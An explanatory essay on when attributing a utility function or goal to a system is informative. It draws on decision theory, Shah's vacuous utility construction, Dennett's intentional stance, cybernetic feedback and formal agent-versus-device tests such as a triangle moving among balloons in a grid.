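# When attributing a utility function to a system is meaningful

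## What a utility function is, and why one can always be found

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that an observer can describe a system as choosing the available outcome with the highest number. Economists write utility functions for shoppers and investors, biologists use similar functions for foraging animals, and AI researchers use them to describe programs that play games or run errands. People do something similar without numbers when they say that a moth wants to reach the lamp.

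Every behaviour, even a stone's, fits some utility function, so we learn nothing about a worm or a language model by finding one that fits it. Attributing a utility function becomes informative when it helps someone predict what a simpler description would miss. People disagree about when that happens and whether it depends on how complex the system is.

### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

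The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* introduces preference roughly as a comparison in which somebody finds one option more desirable or choice-worthy than another. There is an old disagreement about what a preference is. Some economists work with revealed preference, which an observer infers from what somebody chose when they could have had something else. For these economists, a preference is only a pattern in the choices. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement that lies behind the choices and explains them. With a bacterium or a box of electronics, an observer has only the pattern to start from.

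Preferences over a finite list of options can be represented by numbers if they are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, at least one is as good as the other. Transitive means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The options can then be ranked from worst to best, and any numbers that increase with rank will represent the preferences. For three options, 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 50 and 51.

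The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose somebody finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If they start with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then hand over C plus a little money to get A back. They now have A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat. Philosophers and AI researchers use the term "coherence arguments" for arguments like this, in which inconsistent preferences lead to a sure loss.

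Numbers that record only an order cannot show how much better one option is than another. For that, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used gambles, as Frank Ramsey had before them. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Offer this traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until they no longer care which they get. Say this happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, then Bangkok must count as

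1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The sum on the left is the lottery's expected utility, found by multiplying each prize's utility by its probability and adding the results. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and obey some further principles, numbers can be assigned to the prizes so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility.

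The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, and every new number would be four times the old one plus one. Both sets of numbers describe the same traveller, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The traveller's choices determine the relative sizes of the gaps (Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on either scale), but not the unit or the zero point. Saying only that food has a utility of 7 for some animal therefore means nothing, and nobody can compare that 7 with another animal's 5.

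The reference article *utility function* uses chocolate ice cream to warn against a related confusion. The utility of ice cream to somebody is only a measure of how strongly they pursue it compared with other things, not a further substance they hope to obtain by pursuing it.

### Shah's construction

A policy is the full rule by which a system turns what it has sensed so far into what it does next. For a system that acts in steps, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a rule that takes the history, meaning all the actions and observations so far, and returns a probability for each possible next action. A policy also covers histories that never occur, so it contains more than any recording of the system's behaviour could.

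In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used policies to answer a popular argument about advanced AI. The argument went like this: a very capable system would not leave itself open to money pumps, so its choices would maximise expected utility, so it would pursue some goal with all its skill, possibly at humanity's expense. Shah replied that maximising expected utility is no restriction on behaviour, and he gave a recipe. Take any policy whatever, and suppose for now that it picks a single action after each history. For a history h and an action a, let

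U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the policy does after h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, whichever history the world produces. No step can yield more, so its expected total is the highest possible. A system that departs from the policy after a history that actually arises receives less. The same reasoning applies to any policy, whether the system is a chess champion or a robot that twitches on the floor.

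If the system's own action can end the run, departing from the policy might score higher than following it. Suppose the policy shuts the system down at step 3, for a total of 3. A rival that refuses loses the point for that step, then follows the policy again until step 10 and scores 9. Awarding nothing from the first departure onwards fixes this, since the rival then scores 2. An earlier construction by Leike and colleagues also bases reward on the whole history, giving the reward if and only if that history belongs to a chosen set. They wanted to show that a suitable reward function exists for any behaviour a user might want. If a policy chooses actions at random, U can give 1 to every action it might take. The policy still scores the maximum, but so does every other mixture of the same actions. A utility function that gives everything the same number fits all policies.

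A small example shows what is missing. A box with one lamp and two levers presses the left lever when the lamp is red and the right lever when the lamp is green. If only the present colour matters, Shah's function looks like this.

| Lamp | Press left | Press right |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | ? | ? |

Suppose someone adds a blue lamp. An observer who has seen the box respond only to red and green cannot fill in the blue row beforehand, and will write a 1 under whichever lever the box then presses. Someone who already knew the box's whole policy could fill in the row in advance, but only by copying the lever from that policy.

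Unlike Shah's function, the description "it wants the food" can be tested against what the box does. Suppose that food has been behind the left lever on red trials and behind the right one on green trials, and that the box can detect where the food is. If the food is on the left on the first blue trial, the description predicts a press on the left, and a press on the right would count against it. Shah's function would fit either press, so it is a vacuous attribution: a goal or utility function that fits whatever the system does and so rules nothing out.

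How much a utility function tells us about a system depends on what counts as an outcome. Shah's function scores histories and actions. Suppose instead that the function may score only snapshots of the world, and that a system keeps circling between three places although it could stop at any of them. If one place had a higher utility than the others, stopping there would beat walking on, so the circling maximises utility only if all three places score the same. Restricting outcomes to snapshots therefore gives some content to the claim that the system maximises utility. Shah grants this but asks why anyone should assume that a system's utility function concerns snapshots. People often care about sequences. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of an airline that boasts of money-pumping a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then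 paid to fly back, when the customer wanted to spend some time in Paris and come home.

### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a second way that attributing a utility function can be empty, even with a sensible list of outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to know whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Because people make mistakes, the machine has to infer both a reward function R, which serves as the utility function, and a planner p, which represents everything that leads from R to behaviour, including the mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits a person if the planner, given R, produces that person's policy.

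Far too many pairs of planner and reward function fit the observed policy. Any reward function fits if the planner ignores it and produces that policy regardless. A more troubling case involves a planner that does respond to its reward function. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R. In the case of the box, one pair is a competent planner with a reward function that rewards food, and the other is a planner that reliably picks the worst option according to a reward function that penalizes food. Both press left on red, and they agree about the blue lamp and every other trial that anyone could run, so further observation cannot separate them.

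Choosing the simpler explanation does little to separate the two pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and two minus signs add almost nothing to that length. Which pair appears to have the extra signs may even depend on the programming language. Their other examples include an indifferent planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does, which is Shah's function again. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, since running the pair yields the policy. These degenerate pairs need only the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum length.

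The remaining claim, that the sensible pair is more complicated, is a conjecture. It rests on the idea that a sensible pair has to record which parts of behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, so a full account would have to specify how much of each price came from taste and how much from the number. This argument is plausible but hardly decisive. Physicists also explain what they see with a pair, laws of nature plus initial conditions, and someone could put all the information into the initial conditions and none into the laws. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. The sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, since no one has shown otherwise. Even so, the problem of the reversed sign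 would remain, because it doesn't depend on the sensible pair being complicated.

How much this matters depends on what the attribution is for. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes ascribing preferences to predict somebody from ascribing them to find out what they want and give them more of it. For the second purpose, the choice between R and −R matters, because a machine that served −R would be a disaster for its owner. For prediction, the two pairs are interchangeable, and an observer loses nothing by adopting the one with the competent planner. But the behaviour does not establish that the planner is competent, so the observer is still making an assumption, as is anyone who says that a rat wants food. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and think people must share some, since they often agree about who wants what.

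### Replies to Shah

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's proof but thinks it misses the connection that matters. One program predicts the twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks those that score highest on a utility function built to favour what the robot actually does. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. With a chess program the comparison can go the other way, since asking what a player who wanted to win would do is far less work than tracing the code by hand. On Fernandez's account, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. Shah's function exists for every system, but using it never shortens the predicting program, so its existence doesn't show that a system is goal-directed.

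Fernandez also has a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to an observer if treating it that way is the observer's best way of predicting it. Shah objected that this version is too broad. Many people without technical training can best predict a laptop by assuming it has a goal, but that is no reason to fear the laptop. The objection works against the looser version because an observer's ignorance can be mistaken for a property of the machine. It has less force against the version about program length, which compares descriptions without reference to an observer. However, no general method exists for finding the shortest program, so in practice researchers compare particular models that somebody has written down. Several groups have built formal measures on that comparison.

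Grace objects on different grounds. Shah's argument is about logical possibility, but for real systems it matters which behaviours are likely. Any behaviour could be coherent, but systems under pressure to become coherent are more likely to behave in some ways than others. The pressure may come from the system itself, if it can notice and resolve its own conflicts, from whoever builds or selects it, or from competition with less wasteful rivals.

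Grace adds that coherence depends on a system's actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. In one example, an assistant program signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then gets $1 off by agreeing to evening-only use. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes the upgrade was for. Some utility function ranks that exact sequence first. But if the program prefers more money to less and better memberships to worse ones, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. Grace also compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the stop, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off before long.

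Grace guesses that such revision usually makes a system more goal-directed, meaning that the outcome it tends to bring about explains more of its behaviour. For example, a creature that trades red balls at inconsistent rates, from ten to fifteen blue balls each, is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of trades. It is unclear how strong the pressure is. Grace points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the arguments may not apply at all to a creature with nothing like preferences.

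The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that Grace never says what these internal preferences are. The essay comes closest to a definition in a footnote, which describes a preference as something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo compares utility with the health points in a computer game. Theorems about health points may hold inside the game, and health is real, but a surgeon trying to build a liver with the most health points would not know where to begin. Shah accepts that a system with weak goals may drift towards stronger ones, but denies that intelligence alone guarantees any goals to begin with.

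Ngo is right that nobody has a general account of what a preference is inside a machine or an animal. But the footnote has more content than he suggests, because a system can fail to meet the condition "across a range of circumstances" if an observer names the outcomes beforehand.

### Three stances and three tests

*Intentional Systems*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), treats attributing beliefs and desires to a system as one of three ways to predict its behavior, with a chess computer as the example. Taking the physical stance means predicting from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice except for breakdowns such as a missing plug. Taking the design stance means predicting from the program, on the assumption that each part does its job. Taking the intentional stance means treating the machine as a rational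 agent that has information about the board and wants to win, and working out its most reasonable move. Dennett held that the intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think the design is close to optimal and the other two stances are impractical, and he later extended the argument to thermostats. One person can use all three stances on the same machine, as its opponent, its redesigner and its repairman.

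The design stance still refers to what parts are for. A more minimal alternative to attributing a goal is a device description, which maps inputs directly to outputs without mentioning a goal, such as "left on red, right on green". We can use three questions to decide whether a goal is worth attributing when such a description is available.

1. Does the goal description restrict what may happen? An observer should be able to name in advance something the system might do that would count against it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. No route is better than any other, so random wandering is as good a way of seeking the cheese as any. The goal has to be something the system can affect and could fail to reach.

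2. Does it predict better than a device description of similar length? For two lamps it does not, since "left on red, right on green" is as short as the story about food and just as accurate. With a hundred lamps the device description may need a hundred lines, while the goal still takes one, plus the means of locating the food. The limit on length matters because a long enough table can reproduce any record of behaviour.

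3. Does it still predict after an intervention, a deliberate change to the system or its surroundings, made to see which description survives? Put the food behind the right lever on red trials. The device description predicts left and the goal predicts right. Interventions can also narrow a goal down. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether their mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger, and conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, only a measure of how well a model fits a system. Even so, swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand would show which of those models fits better. The result may also expose a proxy, a cue that the system follows because it usually goes with the food, such as a smell. A proxy is a new hypothesis and needs a new trial. An observer who instead meets every failure by redescribing the goal, so that the box turns out to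 have wanted food on the left when the lamp is red, is filling in Shah's table one row at a time.

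## Stones, thermostats and boiling water

Saying that a stone thrown off a cliff wants to be on the ground correctly predicts that it will end up there, but not the path it will take. A spiral or a slow drift like a feather's would fit that desire just as well. An observer needs Newton's laws to predict the path, and those laws already predict the landing. Suppose the stone leaves a 20-metre cliff horizontally at 5 metres per second, and gravity adds roughly 10 metres per second to its downward speed every second. After t seconds, the stone is 5t metres out and has fallen 5t² metres. It is therefore 5 metres out and 15 metres up after one second, and it lands after two seconds, 10 metres from the foot of the cliff.

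Physicists can also write the same laws as a minimisation. Among all the paths that would take the stone from the cliff edge to its landing place in exactly two seconds, the real one has the lowest "action", which is kinetic energy minus potential energy, summed over the flight. An observer could call the negative of the action the stone's utility function, and maximising it would predict every point on the path. But this restates Newton's law, and it takes the time and place of landing as given. The stone does nothing to secure them, so if someone builds a ledge halfway down, it lands on the ledge and stays there.

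Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considers the lectern in his lecture room. He attributes to it the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because everyone already knew it would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to match. Lightning is harder to dismiss, because treating it as having desires gives some practical guidance. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path, so the way to protect a water pump is to offer a better path and make it more obvious. This helps someone decide where to put a wire, though not how thick the wire should be.

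### A thermostat and its possible jobs

A thermostat might follow the rule "boiler on below 19 degrees, off above 21". Someone could also say that it wants the room at about 20 degrees. The two descriptions are about equally short, and on an ordinary day they predict the same things. Their predictions differ when somebody interferes. If a candle burns under the sensor in a freezing room, the boiler stays off, as the rule predicts once it refers to the temperature at the sensor. If an electrician connects the switch to an air conditioner instead of the boiler, the thermostat will keep cooling a cold room. An observer can still attribute the goal in both cases by adding that the candle has fooled the thermostat and that it doesn't know about the new wiring. But with these additions, the description of what the thermostat wants is longer than the rule and predicts nothing that the rule doesn't.

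*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" that separates a thermostat from an animal. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and probably no single chemical mechanism covers all those episodes while leaving out everything else the animal does. The episodes share only the animal's desire for food. In a thermostat, one temperature-sensitive switch covers every case, so attributing a goal to it isn't needed to unify its behavior.

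The thermostat's supposed beliefs are also hardly about anything. Dennett grants it about half a dozen (the room is too cold, the boiler is on), then takes them back because the thermostat has no concept of heat or boilers. That leaves only the formula "if A should be more F, do K". The control box's state is about a particular boiler only because the box is wired to that boiler. With different attachments, the same box could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

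Dennett then improves the device by giving it an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition rules out some of the jobs the device could have been doing. It would now be very hard to reuse as a train's speed control, because a train has nothing that corresponds to all of the shivering people, the fuel dealer and the Winnipeg winter. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, although Dennett says this never happens in principle. The improved device would also detect a change in its surroundings and adjust to it, while the simple thermostat cannot distinguish heat from water.

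For Dennett, there is no particular point between thermostat and person where real belief begins. The differences are of degree, but they are so great that understanding the simple system helps little with understanding the complex one. Separate links to the world, together with internal states that depend on one another, narrow down what a system's states could be about. The number of parts is irrelevant here, since a heap of gravel has more parts than a thermostat.

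The narrowing determines what the system's states are about, but not whether the system is pursuing or avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann pair a planner that always picks the worst option with a reward function whose sign is reversed. This pair fits the improved thermostat as well as it fits the box with two levers. Dennett rules it out by assumption, because he attributes to a system the desires it ought to have.

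### Patterns that a physicist could miss

An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without saying that it wants anything. The philosopher Robert Nozick turned this into an objection to Dennett's view of belief. Suppose that Martians could predict Wall Street particle by particle, as engineers predict thermostats. People would then seem to have beliefs only to observers who couldn't make such predictions. Dennett replied that taking the intentional stance is a choice, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. Countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't see this have missed something about the world. This reply is much weaker for the thermostat, because the engineer's rule already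 covers what would happen if the details were different.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used data compression to make the idea more exact. An example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, and describing the stripes takes far fewer. If nine dots are the wrong colour, listing them adds about 10 bits each, so the message is still much shorter than 900 bits. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list would take over 2,000 bits, but an efficient code needs only about 730. If half are wrong, no code can be expected to save any bits, and the pattern has gone. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. This last condition is meant to keep a pattern's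 reality from depending on the limitations of any particular observer.

By this standard, the stone's path and the thermostat's temperature log also contain real patterns, which Newton's laws and the switching rule capture. Compression can show that a pattern exists, but whether a goal describes it best depends on how well other descriptions fit.

Dennett's example of a system best predicted by assigning it a goal comes from John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell will be off. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could predict its next move by using the rule to calculate the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks, or by treating the arrangement as a chess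 player and looking for White's best move. The second method will usually work, unless the program plays badly or stray patterns drift in and break the machine.

The stone and the chess player both obey laws that fit in a sentence or two. Applying those laws takes a line of arithmetic for the stone, but for the chess player it takes a calculation that nobody would attempt by hand. Attributing a goal to the chess player therefore mostly saves calculation. A count of bits doesn't measure this saving, because the starting grid and the rule together already describe every later tick exactly. Dennett discusses trading the amount of calculation against errors, but his official criterion is based only on length. The description in terms of chess is also shorter, but only because it leaves out nearly everything about the cells.

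The criterion also allows rival accounts of a system's goals. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, with different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Each predicts her behavior far better than chance, but they sometimes disagree, both about whether she will order steak or lobster and about much more serious matters. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and their errors may follow no pattern that could be used to improve either account. In that case, Dennett says, no deeper fact makes one account the true one. An observer can choose between the two patterns on practical grounds, but whether a pattern predicts anything doesn't depend on the observer. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. Dennett doesn't say whether his view makes him a realist about beliefs,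 and leaves that label to anyone who finds it helpful.

### Purpose as feedback

An older tradition looked for purpose in how a system corrects itself. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave the best-known version. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device did not succeed, but working on it got Wiener thinking about machines that act to close the gap between how things are and how they should be.

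Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. They admit that this is vague and rely on examples. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, but a clock is not, because its movement has no final condition. Nor is a gun, because someone can fire it at random. A thrown stone doesn't qualify either, because all its energy comes from the throw.

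The more precise part of their account is negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next. A torpedo that picks up more of the ship's sound on its left turns left until the two sides match. But a machine that overcorrects as it steers towards a moving light will swing back harder, overshoot by more, and eventually miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed something very similar in patients with damage to the cerebellum, who swing a glass of water more and more widely as it nears the mouth. Knowing only that the patient wants a drink would not lead anyone to expect this swinging.

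The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that the definitions were too broad. In a footnote to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, a motionless object is behaving when others move around it. He also took "correlation" to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship, as a stone does with the ground it lies on. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to practically everything in their paper. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of a car chasing a man down a road if a mechanical guidance system were driving instead of a human. It might make none for the next few seconds, but if the man ran indoors, a human driver could get out and follow him.

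Feedback also has trouble explaining the pursuit of goals that don't exist. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, and no signal from either can have corrected their course. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, credit this objection to the philosopher Israel Scheffler. They also describe an approach developed by Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, which characterizes goal-directed systems by persistence and plasticity. Persistence means that the system returns to its course after a disturbance, as when a torpedo follows a pod of whales for a while and then turns back toward the ship. Plasticity means that it can reach the goal from many starting points.

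A marble in a bowl shows both plasticity and persistence, but Nagel didn't accept that it was goal-directed. He added a third requirement, orthogonality, to exclude results of simple physical law. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement somewhat obscure. Roughly, it says that the part that makes the correction must be able to vary independently of the error. A boiler controlled by a thermostat meets the requirement, because somebody could cut the wire between them and leave the boiler off in a cold room. The marble doesn't, because its position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back. The biologist Ernst Mayr preferred to say that a goal-directed process follows an evolved program. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed too and doesn't look goal-directed. Okasha notes that both men tested their definitions against a list of cases they already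 felt sure about. This assumes that the list marks a real division in nature, which is what they needed to show.

Lee and McShea put the definition aside and tried to measure the two properties in systems that most people already call goal-directed. They measure persistence by how much more often something moves towards the goal than it would by chance. On a line, a random walker takes half its steps towards the goal, so a creature that does so 70% of the time has a bias of 20 percentage points. Nagel's test for plasticity was whether a system can reach the goal from various starting points. Even a random walker eventually does so on an unbounded line or plane, so Lee and McShea measure how much longer the route becomes as the starting point moves away from the goal. Plasticity is perfect if starting 10 centimetres further away adds 10 centimetres to the route, and much lower if it adds 50.

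They applied both measures to bacteria moving up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. Persistence and plasticity seemed partly independent, which they took to suggest that goal-directedness may be two or more things, each of which comes in degrees and depends on circumstances. The measures have no threshold, and the observer has to name the goal beforehand. A marble in a bowl would presumably score well on both if the observer named the bottom as its goal.

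### Bubbles and a steam engine

A participant in an online discussion of agency conjectured that vapour bubbles "maximising their volume" in a pot of boiling water do not differ in kind from bacteria climbing a sugar gradient. The bubbles can be tested in the same way as the thermostat. Surface tension squeezes small bubbles harder than large ones. In water at 105 degrees Celsius and ordinary pressure, the vapour can overcome this squeeze and make a bubble grow only if the bubble's radius is more than about six thousandths of a millimetre. Smaller bubbles collapse. Much of the noise of a kettle before it boils comes from bubbles that form on the hot bottom, rise into cooler water and collapse there, so these bubbles do not maximise their volume. An observer could say that bubbles maximise their volume when they are large enough and the water is hot enough, but those conditions come from the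 physics.

A bacterium's receptors are linked to its motors by a chain of chemical reactions, and an experimenter can break that chain while leaving the sugar and the ability to swim intact. A bubble in boiling water has no such chain, because the same pressure responds to the heat and makes the bubble grow. The two differ in kind by Nagel's requirement but only in degree by Dennett's, and perhaps not by much. The conjecture is right that "it goes where there is more of something" describes both, and that such a phrase is too weak to establish a goal.

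James Watt's governor for steam engines is a harder case, since it has real feedback. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. At a steady speed the angle θ between each arm and the shaft satisfies

cos θ = g / (lω²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arm and ω is the speed of rotation. Arms half a metre long stand at about 37 degrees when the shaft turns at 5 radians per second, and at about 56 degrees when it turns at 6. The angle therefore carries information about the speed.

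In 2020, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg redescribed the steam engine's governor as a system that makes inferences. They wrote its equations in the language of active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as two ways of reducing prediction errors. In this version, the governor has a model of the engine, and it adjusts its estimates and the valve to bring what it senses and what it expects closer together. They took the model to be the observer's and did not conclude that governors think. They worried that a theory that can describe almost any system this way may explain little about the systems that do think.

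The simpler claim that the governor wants a constant speed does give a prediction, but a slightly wrong one, because the engine runs more slowly under a heavier load. We can predict this from the mechanism. A heavier load requires the valve to stay further open, which means the balls have to hang lower, and they hang lower only when the engine runs more slowly.

### Treating systems as if they were agents

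Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and colleagues have spent several years on the general form of this problem. They ask when an observer can consistently treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether it really is one. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor dealt with beliefs in 2021, and Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added goals. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must act to earn rewards while seeing only part of the situation.)

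To interpret a machine, the observer imagines a world with hidden states and models how those states change and produce the machine's inputs. The observer also maps each internal state of the machine to a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if each input moves the machine to a state that stands for the belief revised by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given evidence. To count as an agent, the machine must also produce the best outputs available, given those beliefs and some set of rewards.

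A very simple device can meet these conditions. One example is a counter that goes up by one when it receives a 1 and down by one when it receives a 0. An observer can interpret each 1 as heads and each 0 as tails, from an imaginary coin that lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time. Each head triples the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail divides them by three. If the observer reads a count of n as odds of 3ⁿ to 1, the counter follows Bayes' rule perfectly. It becomes an optimal agent if it also has a green lamp that lights when the count is positive and a red lamp that lights otherwise, and the observer imagines a reward for correctly naming the coin's bias.

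The machine may actually be counting people through a turnstile, with no coin involved. The interpretation is still allowed, because Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent with one another, not correct about the machine's surroundings. This requirement is weak because the observer can invent the world. Odds of 9ⁿ to 1 would work equally well, with a more biased coin. A world with only one hidden state works for any machine, since there is nothing in it to learn.

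McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore a system's internal states and consider only its behaviour. Their observer imagines an environment that sometimes gives a success signal, which the system cannot see. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success. They prove that every policy is optimal for some such environment, and that a policy can be the only optimal one for some environment exactly when it is deterministic. A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because if it is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes. For a deterministic policy, the observer can imagine an environment much like Shah's repaired function, in which success becomes impossible after the first departure from the policy.

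The beliefs in these interpretations can depend on the goal. Suppose a system's first step succeeds with a probability of 0.9 and leads to place X, and otherwise fails and leads to place Y. The two places look the same. In X a further success requires action A, and in Y a first success requires action B. The system needs only one success, so it should choose B. An observer who looks only at its behaviour from the second step onwards can therefore interpret the system as being certain that it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, in which the system updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but also as if it had learned that it has not yet succeeded.

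In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use their results to question whether anyone can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. They have in mind a Bayesian method that defines a class of agents and a class of non-agents, then compares the two. Their doubt is justified for any test that allows every imaginable environment. It is weaker for a test that restricts the environments beforehand or penalises those with longer descriptions, because an environment that punishes every departure from a policy has to contain a description of that policy.

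McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework gives no way to judge one interpretation more natural than another. They also doubt that it will often be fruitful to explain a real agent's behavior by attributing to it a belief that it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that the solution lies in considering limits on memory and computation. Under such limits, their result about deterministic policies can fail. For example, a driver who cannot remember whether they have passed an exit may do best by turning off at random, so the only optimal policy without memory can be a random one.

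## Objects moving in a grid: measuring what a goal predicts

McGregor and colleagues note that an observer can generally interpret the same system as an agent in many different ways. Having to list a few possible goals first leaves the observer with much less choice. Orseau, McGill and Legg did this in *Agents and Devices* (2018) for a triangle moving around a small maze on a computer screen. They listed the goals it might have and the rules it might follow without any goal, then used Bayes' rule to compare how well the two lists predicted its path.

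### A triangle among balloons

The maze has walls, empty squares and four stationary balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). At each step the triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. The experimenters steered the triangle themselves, so they could try the method on any path they liked.

A device, in their sense, reacts only to its own last move and to the kind of square directly in front of it. With 4 possible last moves and 6 kinds of square, it can meet 24 situations. A device is a table that gives a move for each situation, and there are about 280 trillion such tables. Orseau and colleagues averaged over all of them, as well as over unreliable devices that make each move only with some probability. An observer who uses this average in effect starts out knowing nothing about the triangle's habits and learns them along the way. If the triangle has met a situation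 n times and moved left in k of them, the observer gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) to a left move the next time. This is 1/4 on the first visit, 2/5 after one move to the left, and 11/14 after ten out of ten.

The list contains only four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, Orseau and colleagues worked out the best moves from every square. They assumed that a triangle with that goal makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They then averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1 and over the four balloons, so the observer doesn't need to know the triangle's goal or competence beforehand.

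Suppose the triangle takes 20 steps, and each is the only best move towards the red balloon. Averaging over ε gives this path a probability of 1/21, and averaging over the balloons reduces it to about 1/84. If every move were random, the probability would be about one in a trillion. Because such small numbers are awkward, Orseau and colleagues report the negative log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability without its minus sign. For this path it is 4.4 if we assume the triangle has a goal and 27.7 if we assume it moves at random. A lower value means the assumption predicted the path better.

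The two kinds of description start with even odds. If the average over devices gives the path a probability D and the average over goals gives it a probability G, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the triangle has a goal at

G / (D + G).

The odds are therefore G to D, and they depend only on the gap between the two negative log likelihoods. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the gap was 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the odds were e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The other odds in the table are calculated the same way.

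| Path | Device | Goal | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for a goal |
| Clumsy route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for a goal |
| Random motion | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

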